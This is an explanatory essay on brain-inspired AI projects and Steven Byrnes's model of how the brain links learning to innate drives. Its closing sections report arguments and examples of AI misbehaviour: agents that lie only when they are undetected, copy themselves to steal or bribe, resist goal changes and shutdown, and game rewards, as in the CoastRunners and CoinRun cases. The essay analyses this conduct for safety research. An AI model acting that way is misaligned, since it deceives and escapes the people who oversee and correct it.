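Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, with an IBM supercomputer and, later, mostly Swiss government money. He planned to reconstruct a piece of rat cortex in fine biological detail and work up to whole brains. In 2009 he told an audience that a human brain could be built within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. It reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it could not recognize an object or carry out a task. The project ended in 2024 without a working model of a whole mammalian brain.

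The European Union backed Markram's larger plan as the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with an expected cost of about €1 billion over ten years. Its goals included simulating the human brain, developing new kinds of computer hardware, and improving the treatment of brain diseases. In 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's narrow scientific focus and its management, and Markram lost control of the project the next year. It then moved towards shared tools and data. The project ended in 2023, having cost about €607 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, a research platform called EBRAINS, and models that help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, but it did not produce a simulation of a whole human brain.

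Those results are useful for medicine, but they don't tell us much about how to build an AGI, because copying a circuit's structure doesn't give it a lifetime of experience or reveal which features make it intelligent. The Spaun paper made a similar complaint about earlier large simulations. One reportedly had 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, but had not been shown to perform a variety of tasks.

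### Numenta's memory for sequences

Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn Mountcastle's idea into software. Its system, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), learns to predict what comes next. In the later version of HTM, a layer typically has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each, and an input activates about 40 columns. Two random inputs share fewer than one column on average (40 × 40 / 2,048 ≈ 0.8), so the system rarely confuses them.

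The cells within a column all respond to the same input, but in different contexts. Suppose HTM has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. After A, the input B activates one set of cells in its columns, and after X it activates another set. C also activates different cells in each sequence, so HTM can predict D in one case and Y in the other. If an input arrives that no cell predicted, all the cells in its columns become active, which signals that the input was unexpected. HTM learns continuously from a stream of data, with no separate training stage.

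Numenta used HTM to spot unusual behaviour in computer servers. In one test, it forecast demand for New York taxis about as well as the leading neural networks of the time. But practical HTM systems usually had a single layer and no good method for learning the deep hierarchies Hawkins had in mind. They also had no drives or plans. In *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013), a thread on Numenta's mailing list, someone signing as "Jeff", presumably Hawkins, wrote "Time is on our side" and predicted that intelligent machines would use HTM's main ingredients.

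### How Vicarious's network read a letter

The thread was about Vicarious, a rival company that George had co-founded in 2010 after leaving Numenta. In 2013 Vicarious released a video of its software solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs, and claimed a success rate of 90 percent. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reported that scientists were sceptical, partly because Vicarious had published no paper. The other founder, Scott Phoenix, said he didn't expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

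A 2017 paper described the recursive cortical network (RCN), whose designers took several features from the visual cortex. RCN represents outlines separately from the surfaces inside them, so it can recognize a letter in any colour. It builds letters from curves and corners, which it builds from short line segments. Each segment can shift a little to fit a distorted letter, while sideways connections keep neighbouring segments lined up. Signals also travel downward, from possible letters to the strokes they would explain.

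Suppose the image contains an "m", which we can reduce to three upright strokes. The first two strokes could also be an "n", and so could the last two. RCN therefore has three candidates: a left "n", a right "n" and an "m". *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) works through a network with the same structure as the one in this example, using abstract features and pixels.

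On the first upward pass, no letter has yet accounted for any stroke, so each stroke supports every letter that could have produced it, and all three candidates become active. The candidates then send predictions back down, and each stroke divides its support among the letters that compete to explain it. The "m" accounts for all three strokes, which leaves nothing for the two "n"s to explain. Over further passes, the "n"s lose support and switch off.

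RCN is looking for the most probable combination of letters. Let each candidate have a 10 percent chance of being present before RCN sees the image, and let a stroke appear only if a letter that is present produces it. The combinations that explain all three strokes then have these relative probabilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{“m” alone:} \quad & 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081 \\
\text{two “n”s:} \quad & 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009
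\end{aligned}
$$

Adding one "n" to the "m" also gives 0.009, and all three letters together give 0.001. A single "n" leaves a stroke unexplained, so it scores 0. RCN outputs "m" and identifies which strokes belong to it, so it can also separate the letter from its neighbours. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) shows the opposite case, in which part of the image looks like an "m" but "un" explains the whole better.

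RCN solved 66.6 percent of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles after training on five clean examples of each character, according to Axios's *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. People solve 87.4 percent, according to Inside Science. Vicarious's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) also reported success rates of 64.4 percent on BotDetect, 57.4 percent on Yahoo and 57.1 percent on PayPal. A CAPTCHA is considered broken if a program can solve it 1 percent of the time. A news report reposted by GI-Radar said that rival neural networks used training sets 50,000 times as large, and those networks had to be trained on actual CAPTCHA strings. On a separate test, reading text in photographs, RCN beat deep neural networks while using 300 times less data than they did (George's *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*).

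Vicarious contrasted RCN's built-in "scaffolding" with learning from a blank slate. In Byrnes's sense RCN still learns from scratch, because it starts without knowing any letters. The scaffolding made learning efficient, but its designers had chosen it for images made of outlines and surfaces. George and colleagues admitted in 2020 that learning such complex networks was still a significant challenge. RCN had no comparable method for learning language or making long plans. Vicarious raised $250 million in all, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*, and turned to industrial robots. In 2022 it sold its business to Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent. George and a small team went to DeepMind (Intrinsic's *mission momentum*).

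### What DeepMind borrowed

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, took individual ideas from neuroscience without trying to build a model of the brain. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had researched memory and the hippocampus. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he and three colleagues argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and show that an existing one is worth pursuing. They didn't require an algorithm to be biologically realistic.

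Their main example was the program that learned to play Atari video games. It stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, much as the hippocampus replays recent events during rest. In 2015 the program scored at least 75 percent as well as a professional games tester on 29 of 49 games. But each game needed a newly trained network, and training one network on a second task usually ruined its performance on the first.

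DeepMind's answer to this problem drew on evidence that the brain protects important synapses from change. When a network that has learned task A starts on task B, the method minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task, and the second is a penalty for moving each parameter $\theta_i$ from its old value $\theta^*_{A,i}$. $F_i$ is an estimate of how much task A depends on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With this penalty, a network could learn several games in turn, though it did worse than separate networks trained on one game each.

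It is hard to say how much of DeepMind's progress came from neuroscience. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in 1992 to make reinforcement learning more efficient, so DeepMind could have found it without studying the hippocampus. Its programs also relied on backpropagation, a method that works backward through a network to calculate how each connection contributed to an error. O'Reilly and colleagues considered the standard form of backpropagation biologically implausible.

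### Why none of them became general

Some of these researchers criticized others for choosing the wrong level of detail. O'Reilly and colleagues argued that a perfect copy of the brain would explain nothing because "we already have the full complexity of the real brain". In 2025 George and colleagues similarly criticized large simulations for not explaining what the circuits compute. This is a good explanation of why Blue Brain didn't produce intelligence, and one can fault Soar for having too little detail, since it leaves out the machinery by which people acquire concepts. But Leabra, Spaun and RCN used an intermediate level of detail and didn't become general either. Michael Berry, a neuroscientist who contributed to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), still hopes that circuits repeated across the cortex will reveal useful computations that current AI lacks.

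The lack of a learning rule that works at larger scales explains more of the cases. People wrote the rules in Soar and ACT-R, calculated Spaun's connections, and designed much of RCN's structure. HTM learned by itself but not in deep hierarchies. Leabra fits this explanation least well because it had a general learning rule. But by 2012, a deep network called AlexNet had used backpropagation to learn 1,000 object categories, ten times as many as the Leabra model, from 1.2 million photographs.

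Unequal computing power complicates the comparison. Backpropagation was well known in the 1980s, but it looked much less impressive before researchers had fast graphics chips and large datasets. Nobody gave Leabra's learning rule a comparable trial, so we can't tell whether it would have failed. Spaun's developers likewise expected more computing power to remove many of its limits. But the simulation with 100 billion neurons is evidence that size alone is not enough.

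A more radical explanation is that AI never needed to imitate the brain. In 2020 George and colleagues compared each deep-learning network to an animal adapted to a single niche, and argued that generality would require principles from the neocortex. Large language models have since become far more general than any system in this history, though they share little with the cortex beyond being networks of simple units. So copying the brain isn't necessary for broad competence, but it might still work. None of the brain-inspired projects combined a powerful cortex-like learner with long-term planning and a full set of drives, and Byrnes thinks the central algorithm is still undiscovered. The failure to find it in forty years is consistent with his view, but also with the algorithm being too complicated for anyone to extract from the brain.

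## The two-subsystem model of the brain, 2019 to 2026

Discovering the cortex's learning algorithm would not by itself produce a machine that wants anything. Since 2019 Byrnes has been trying to explain how the brain connects what it learns to what it wants. He began by asking how a child who gets one cookie can resent seeing Alice get two. If the cortex learns from scratch, the pattern of neurons that represents this situation differs from child to child, so the genome can't wire that pattern to a built-in circuit for resentment, and the circuit itself can't represent cookies.

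Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and consists mainly of the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and runs programs that the genome largely specifies.

The Steering Subsystem has its own sensory processing. Signals from the eyes go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a small structure in the brainstem, and taste signals divide in the same way. Byrnes says he would deliberately build this duplication into an AGI, because a built-in reflex needs a detector whose location the genome can specify in advance, and the visual cortex has no such detector. The neuroscientist David Linden, by contrast, has cited the duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design. The Steering Subsystem's detectors cover only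 a short list of things, such as faces, snakes and sweet tastes. To respond to cookies or debts, it needs some kind of translation from the learned world model, which predictors provide in Byrnes's model.

### Flinching before the ball arrives

Suppose a golfer often hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later gets hit in the face. She soon learns to flinch at the shout. *The short-term predictor* (Byrnes, revised 2026) describes a simple circuit that could learn this. The circuit receives context signals, which carry information about activity elsewhere in the brain, and its output triggers the flinch. A supervisor signal arrives a moment later and indicates what the output should have been. In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens the connections to the output from context signals that tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal.

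A hardwired reflex that responds to fast-approaching objects works from birth. The predictor has to learn from a few blows first, but it can then use learned context, such as being on a golf course. It can also learn faster than a reinforcement learner, because the supervisor supplies the right answer, while a reward only indicates how good the last attempt was.

Byrnes estimates that the cerebellum contains about 300,000 of these predictors, which send signals slightly early to make up for delays elsewhere in the nervous system. He hasn't simulated this, and the rest of his model doesn't depend on it.

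An animal can't decide what to do by prediction alone. If I predict that I'll sing and then I sing, my prediction is correct, but it would be just as correct if I predicted that I'd dance and then danced. Something else has to make one choice better than the other.

### How a bell comes to predict food

A long-term predictor is a short-term predictor whose output can become its own supervisor. Byrnes's main example is digestive enzymes, which are more useful if the body starts making them before a meal. The predictor outputs a guess about how much enzyme the body needs, and a fixed circuit in the Steering Subsystem handles the guess in one of two ways:

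- In **defer-to-predictor mode**, the circuit accepts the guess, and sends the same number back as the supervisor signal.
- In **override mode**, the circuit replaces the guess with a number of its own. The number is high if there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, and 0 if enzyme production has gone on for a long time without any food.

After each moment, the predictor revises the guess it made a moment earlier:

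$$P(c_{t-1}) \leftarrow P(c_{t-1}) + \alpha\,\bigl[S_t - P(c_{t-1})\bigr]$$

Here $P(c_{t-1})$ is the predictor's guess in the earlier context, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The supervisor signal $S_t$ equals the new guess $P(c_t)$ in defer-to-predictor mode and the circuit's number $R_t$ in override mode. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, which the maze agent used to spread value backward from the food.

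Suppose a dog hears a bell, then footsteps, and then gets food. The food triggers an override of 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the guesses for the bell and the footsteps both start at 0. On the first run, the guess for the bell stays at 0 because the guess for the footsteps is also 0. When the food arrives, the guess for the footsteps rises halfway to 10, reaching 5. On the second run, the guess for the bell rises halfway to that 5, reaching 2.5.

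| Run | Guess at the bell, after the run | Guess at the footsteps, after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 9.4 |

After many runs, both guesses are close to 10. The food no longer causes much error, but the bell does, because it comes without warning and raises the guess from about 0 to about 10. If the food fails to arrive, the circuit eventually overrides the guess with 0, which produces an error of about −10.

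Wolfram Schultz's group had recorded the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. According to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*, once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue preceded a treat, the extra dopamine came at the cue instead of the treat. When the treat didn't follow, the neurons' firing fell below its background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then at the Salk Institute, recognized this as a temporal-difference signal. Byrnes believes that dopamine carries the supervisor signal, or something closely related to it, to predictors in the striatum and amygdala. The recordings are good evidence that the brain does some kind of temporal-difference learning, but not that it does his version in particular.

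A standard objection is that this kind of learning works backward only one step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds per step, someone would need about 10 million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes replies that thoughts last longer than the steps. The thought "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride to the restaurant through the first bite, so a single correction at that bite can change the guess on the next bus ride.

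Byrnes also applies the model to a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, then suddenly felt fine and stayed that way. On Byrnes's account, the fear predictors kept producing the same output because nothing in their context changed, and the Steering Subsystem kept acting on it. Eventually a fixed circuit overrode the prediction and calmed his body, and the resulting error retrained the predictors. The model fits the story well, but one anecdote can't rule out other explanations.

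Byrnes's predictor learns to predict the next override, whereas a textbook value function predicts the sum of all future rewards. If a second helping worth 4 followed the dog's food, the textbook function would learn to output 14 at the bell (ignoring discounting), while Byrnes's predictor would still learn to output 10. He prefers his version partly because he doesn't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. This is weak evidence, and he doesn't think much depends on the choice.

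### One pass through the loop

Byrnes thinks the brain has perhaps hundreds of these predictors, which he calls thought assessors, each with its own supervisor. One might predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps, and another the release of the stress hormone cortisol. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent cookies, but it can wire up the goosebumps assessor, because that assessor's output has the same meaning in everyone. The assessor then learns which thoughts lead to goosebumps.

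A programmer could lay out the whole system as a loop. Suppose a woman is sitting downstairs and feels cold:

1. The cortex, in the role Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, produces a thought: "I'll go upstairs and put on my sweater." Her senses and her world model limit what she can think. She can't think that she is already wearing the sweater, for example.
2. The thought assessors convert the thought into a scorecard, a list of numbers that predict such things as warmth, pain and how good the thought will turn out to be overall.
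3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own senses, such as her skin temperature. It adjusts her hormones and heart rate, and calculates the thought's valence, a single number for how good the thought is, all things considered.
4. If the valence is positive, the cortex keeps the thought and begins to act on it. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
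5. The Steering Subsystem sends supervisor signals back to the assessors, which adjust their predictions. The cortex learns to produce thoughts with higher valence, and also corrects its world model whenever it mispredicts what she will see, hear or feel.

In a brain, all five would run continuously and at the same time. While she climbs the stairs, nothing good has happened yet, so the Steering Subsystem defers to the assessor that guesses valence, and the guess keeps her walking. When she puts on the sweater, the warmth triggers an override.

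An experiment published by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in 2013 suggests why the brain needs more than a valence assessor. They taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. A single stored value for the lever would still have been negative, so the rats would have turned away. In Byrnes's model, a separate assessor predicts the taste of salt, and the Steering Subsystem, which has detected the shortage, overrides the negative valence guess.

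Adam Marblestone calls the model a "remarkable synthesis" in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. He had commented on drafts of Byrnes's series, and in 2016 he had proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialized cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Ellis and Solms independently reached a similar division in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*. They propose that primary emotional systems guide the development of a neocortex that has no innate cognitive modules. Byrnes presents much of the detail as his own belief rather than as neuroscientific consensus. For instance, he says he has no very solid evidence for the hundreds of small assessors in the amygdala and nearby areas.

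### How valence selects a plan

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes stresses that valence belongs to a thought, not an activity. The thought "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence, while "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence. Someone with mixed feelings about the gym may alternate between the two, and what they do depends on which thought they end up with.

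Valence also differs from pleasure. Climbing the stairs isn't pleasant, but the thought of getting the sweater motivates the woman to keep going. Byrnes considers it almost a tautology that people do what has positive valence. If someone does something they dread, some aspect of it must have appealed to them, even if it was only getting it over with.

Byrnes thinks the cortex has to compare plans one after another, because complicated thoughts use many of the same neurons. You think of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and the second thought persists only if its valence compares well with that of the first. Adam Johnson and David Redish found something similar in rats in 2007. When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, neurons in its hippocampus that represent places became active as if the rat were moving down one path and then the other. Byrnes suspects that valence descends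 from a much older mechanism like the one bacteria use to navigate. A bacterium swims straight while conditions improve and turns in a random direction more often when they get worse.

Longer plans work the same way. Byrnes once ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and loved it, so his assessors began to give positive valence to thoughts about eating it again. Daydreaming about the cake has a little valence, a workable plan to get some has more, and lifting the fork has more still. Since the brain keeps thoughts with higher valence, he tends to move from daydreaming about the cake to planning how to get some and then carrying out the plan.

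Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this step. *Social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the cake example to illustrate a view it rejects, that general planning in humans grows out of low-level reflexes. Byrnes's view is slightly different. In his model, the cortex can search its world model from early in life, and reflexes only help determine what it searches for. But he doesn't explain how the search produces a good plan, which an engineer would need to know.

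It is also uncertain whether the brain has one final signal for good and bad. Tye (2018), in *Neural Circuit Motifs in Valence Processing*, writes that the brain evolved multiple strategies, at different levels, for evaluating things. Byrnes's model can accommodate many separate evaluations because it has hundreds of assessors, but it still requires them to combine into a signal that keeps or discards the current thought.

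### What MuZero already has

DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, is a useful comparison because its code exists. It has a learned model that predicts the consequences of a move, a critic that estimates how well the game will go from there, and a policy that suggests moves worth considering. Before each move in Go, it simulates hundreds of continuations. The programmers supply the reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The learned model, critic, policy and reward correspond roughly to the brain's world model, valence assessor, source of new thoughts and innate drives, respectively.

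MuZero also differs greatly from the brain in Byrnes's account. It trains its model to predict only rewards, values and its own choice of moves, whereas the cortex learns mostly by predicting everything it senses. The thought assessors output a whole scorecard instead of the single estimate that MuZero's critic produces. MuZero chooses from a list of moves, but a person can decide to phone a friend or reconsider the whole problem. A person can also get a reward just by thinking of something funny, while MuZero's reward depends on the game. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022) describes brain-like AGI as unlike any existing algorithm. Where safety is concerned, though, he expects it to resemble an actor-critic agent with a world model and a "multi-dimensional value function" (the scorecard).

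A programmer could write the predictor in a few lines. In *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), Byrnes argues that a machine learning expert could also write working equivalents of the brain's innate circuits today, if anyone knew exactly what each circuit responds to and does. But nobody knows how to write the Thought Generator, an algorithm that starts with nothing and learns an open-ended world model like a person's, along with the ability to think of good plans.

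### Hunger, parenting and aggression in mice

The best evidence that small, specialized circuits produce innate drives comes from rodents. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used a virus to make AgRP neurons, a type of neuron in the hypothalamus, respond to light. When they shone light into the brains of well-fed mice through an optical fibre, the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, without any training. Activating only about 800 of these neurons was enough to make the mice eat.

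In 2015 Sternson's group found that mice learned to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while their AgRP neurons were active. So besides making an animal eat, these neurons help it learn what to seek and avoid, as the Steering Subsystem is supposed to do. But they aren't the only possible source of hunger. Richard Palmiter's group found in 2005 that adult mice starve if they lose their AgRP neurons, while mice that lose them soon after birth grow up eating almost normally.

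Parenting has a similar control point. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and their colleagues reported in 2014 that they could stop the attacks by using light to activate neurons containing the molecule galanin in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. The males groomed the pups instead. Destroying these neurons in other mice made both males and females much worse parents.

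In 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and their colleagues stimulated part of the ventromedial hypothalamus in male mice. The mice attacked other males, females and an inflated glove. Silencing the same area reversibly reduced fighting between males.

Byrnes points out that researchers have been as successful at finding cell groups for caring behaviour as for violence, and he expects the same to be true of humans. The experiments show that small groups of cells can switch complex behaviour on and off. But a cell group that can start a behaviour need not contain the whole program for it. The mice in the light experiments were also adults, with working cortices and plenty of experience. And grooming pups is very different from a human sense of justice, for which nobody has traced a comparable circuit.

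### Reptiles, newborns and a learning brainstem

The model sounds much like the old idea of a reptilian brain underneath a rational one. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the brain has three layers, a reptilian core, an emotional "limbic system" and a neocortex, which evolution added one after another. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticized this idea in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). They pointed out that all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, and that evolution modified these regions in each lineage instead of adding new ones. They also objected to psychologists who picture self-control as a struggle between a new rational brain and old animal impulses.

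Byrnes calls MacLean's triune brain theory rubbish, and had already distanced himself from it in 2020. He thinks the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, had simple versions of both subsystems, which have grown more elaborate since. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 percent of the brain in frogs, 45 percent in crocodiles, 77 percent in some parrots and 87 percent in humans. Even fruit flies send smells along two routes, one to a structure that learns and the other to one that produces innate responses.

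His model has no struggle between reason and impulse either. Every thought that lasts has passed through both subsystems. A person could think "I'm going to have surgery on my own hypothalamus", and the hypothalamus could help give that thought positive valence because it doesn't understand what the surgery would do. Cesario and colleagues' criticism therefore refutes an account of evolution that Byrnes's model doesn't depend on, though he still has to show that the division exists in today's brains.

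Another objection is that structures below the cortex learn too. Byrnes has accepted much of this. His early version divided the brain into a "neocortex" and a "subcortex" and put the amygdala in the latter, but he later moved it to the learning side. The Learning Subsystem also includes the striatum and cerebellum, which are below the cortex. The hypothalamus changes with experience too, for example by storing a tally of the fights a mouse has won, but Byrnes doesn't count this as learning from scratch. The objection would be more serious if someone found that the hypothalamus learned rich, open-ended patterns by itself. Showing that its neurons respond to a learned cue wouldn't be enough, because the learning could have happened in the assessors that send it signals.

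A reader of *The short-term predictor* raised the opposite problem, that animals can do too much before they have had time to learn. Virginia opossums are born after less than two weeks of gestation, and they immediately climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat. Byrnes thinks the brainstem could do this by following a smell. He cites a 1982 study in which infant rats suckled normally after their cortex was removed, but admits that the cortex is only part of the Learning Subsystem. The reader suggested that evolution might instead preset a few connections in the learning regions, producing crude behaviour that learning later improves. Byrnes doubts this, but says that even if it were true, the brain would still need supervisor signals and a separate set of innate senses.

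### What Byrnes revised in 2026

The 2026 revisions kept the basic loop but changed some of its details. In January, Byrnes backed away from his suggestion that a plan to eat the cake seems more "real" than a daydream because the idea of eating it is more strongly active. Another reader, Eli Tyre, had objected that a vivid fantasy about cake probably activates that idea more than looking up a cash machine on the way to the shop does, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes still thinks the strength of the activation is probably part of the difference, but he expects other signals to matter too. He no longer commits to what they are, though he thinks the assessors can learn to use them.

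In May he rewrote his comparison with textbook reinforcement learning after criticism from Rif Saurous. He now emphasizes that valence is a mixture of reward and value. In override mode it reflects something like a reward, such as the pain of a stubbed toe, and in defer-to-predictor mode it reflects an expectation.

In June Byrnes added a way to pause learning. If your phone reminds you of an appointment while you are considering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, the change in valence has nothing to do with the square root, so the brain shouldn't learn from it. Byrnes proposes that the learning rate briefly drops to zero at such moments, and thinks certain cells in the striatum are responsible. In the model, this pause helps explain how people can return to a half-finished plan without having lost interest in it.

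### Could a planner reason its way to justice?

Byrnes remarks that MuZero would never start pursuing justice if its reward were always 0, which supports a broader claim that planning ability doesn't create goals by itself. With a constant reward of 0, the critic would learn to give every position a value of 0, so the search would have no basis for preferring one line of play to another. More computing power would let it evaluate more positions, but their values would all be 0 too. A better world model would improve MuZero's predictions without making any outcome preferable. Byrnes connects this with the philosopher David Hume's principle that no set of statements about what is the case implies a statement about what ought to be.

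The argument applies to systems that get their goals from reward. A language model trained only to predict text has received no reward in this sense, but it can still write sincere-sounding pleas for justice because it imitates people who wrote them.

Byrnes thinks that people's goals come from innate drives, even the goals that seem to come from reason. Many people feel that their own goals are a counterexample. Someone on a hunger strike for freedom, for instance, may say that the urge to eat comes from their body and the commitment to freedom comes from reason. If you ask them why they care about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills, they may give a reason, but you can ask why they care about that too. Byrnes believes the questions can end only at something that just feels good or bad.

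He also has to explain why freedom so often wins when hunger is such a strong drive. In his June 2026 revision, he suggests that committing to something requires people to think about themselves, which brings up thoughts of how they look to others. Those thoughts activate social drives such as pride, so these drives have an advantage whenever people plan their own conduct.

Some philosophers reject the premise that every motive must start with a drive. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that recognizing a reason can itself produce a desire. He thought that if I learn I'll be in pain next week, I have a reason to prevent it now even if I don't already want to, and that other people's pain could give me reasons in a similar way. Byrnes's chain of questions doesn't refute this, because Nagel would say it can end with a reason. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes replies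 to moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, that goodness only seems to be out in the world, just as coolness seems to him to be a property of the moon because he likes the moon. That may explain why people would believe in moral facts even if there were none, but it doesn't rule out such facts.

Even if moral facts exist and an AGI discovers them, some mechanism has to make the discovery affect what it does. In Byrnes's design, a thought survives only if it has positive valence, and valence depends ultimately on the reward function that the programmers wrote. Anyone who expects reason to supply good goals would have to describe a different mechanism and explain why a developer would build it.

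## Why such an agent might be ruthless by default, 2022 to 2026

Since valence ultimately depends on the reward function, an agent's character depends on which reward functions programmers know how to write. Byrnes expects the result to be what he calls a ruthless sociopath, unless somebody invents better techniques. Such an agent would lie, cheat and steal whenever that helped it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He has argued this since 2022, most bluntly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.) The optimist says ruthlessness is an oddly specific thing to expect. Byrnes agrees, and accepts that he must give a positive argument for it.

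### The argument in five premises

His case, which he spreads over several essays, comes to this:

1. An agent that does difficult, unfamiliar things gets them done by planning.
2. It chooses between plans according to values it has learned.
3. It learns those values from reward.
4. Ordinary reward functions give people no weight for their own sake.
5. Long-range goals usually give an agent reason to gain power and to resist shutdown.

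The argument for the premise about planning is that an AI couldn't found a company and run it for years by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI has desires about the future and searches for ways to fulfil them, or it imitates people who already know what to do, as he thinks LLMs mostly do. One reader asked how he knew there were only two, and another replied that nobody has got any other method to work. That supports his claim but doesn't prove it. The premise is easier to defend for brain-like AGI, because Byrnes more or less defines it as a system that plans and learns from reward.

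The agent also judges plans by its current values, which is close to a plain description of actor-critic planning. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), Byrnes imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't respond by convincing himself that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by the values he has now. A commenter replied that people fail at this all the time.

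People seem to pick up many of their values from one another, so many resist the claim that values come from reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes seeing a man named Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and joins the queue only if she already likes ice cream. Most observers would also feel some sympathy or scorn for Ahmed, or a slight pull to do as he does, which Byrnes attributes to innate drives. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) objected that people learn much of their morality from culture. The reader argued that hardly anyone minded slavery before the eighteenth century, and that some people are now moved by utilitarian ideas that would have baffled their ancestors. These examples show that values can change a great deal under the same reward function, but not that culture would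 influence an agent with no innate interest in what others think.

The premise about ordinary reward functions is the most likely to stop being true, because it describes the current state of research. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. If programmers penalize lying this way, they can penalize only the lies they detect, so the agent may learn "don't get caught lying" instead of "don't lie". The human reward function is evidence that something better is possible, and Byrnes guesses that its relevant parts amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. But he complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that almost nobody in brain-inspired AI cares about the reward function.

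Researchers call the last premise instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. For example, a user might ask an agent to help her learn Spanish over five years, with her exam results determining its reward. Byrnes suggests that it could do better by making copies of itself to earn or steal money for tutors or for bribing the examiner. It would also protect its goals, just as a man halfway through a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. Byrnes considers this protection of goals a very strong default but not inevitable, since people are often glad that their desires changed as they grew older. Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would weaken its interest in power, but he thinks it would also remove the long-term planning that makes an AGI worth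 building.

### A burning boat and a missed coin

Reinforcement learning has already produced small-scale failures relevant to these premises. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered its boat in circles there, while the boat crashed into others and caught fire. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average. Doing well on a reward as written while defeating its purpose is called specification gaming.

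An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

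An actor-critic agent can make this mistake because it chooses plans using its learned values and receives the reward only afterwards. Byrnes thinks continual learning would usually correct it. A CoinRun agent that kept learning would find that reaching the end of the level no longer brought a reward, and it would have to look for the coin. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions, such as rewriting one's own reward function, and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. For example, people who refuse to try an addictive drug are acting on values that conflict with their reward function, and because they never take the drug, its rewards can't change those values.

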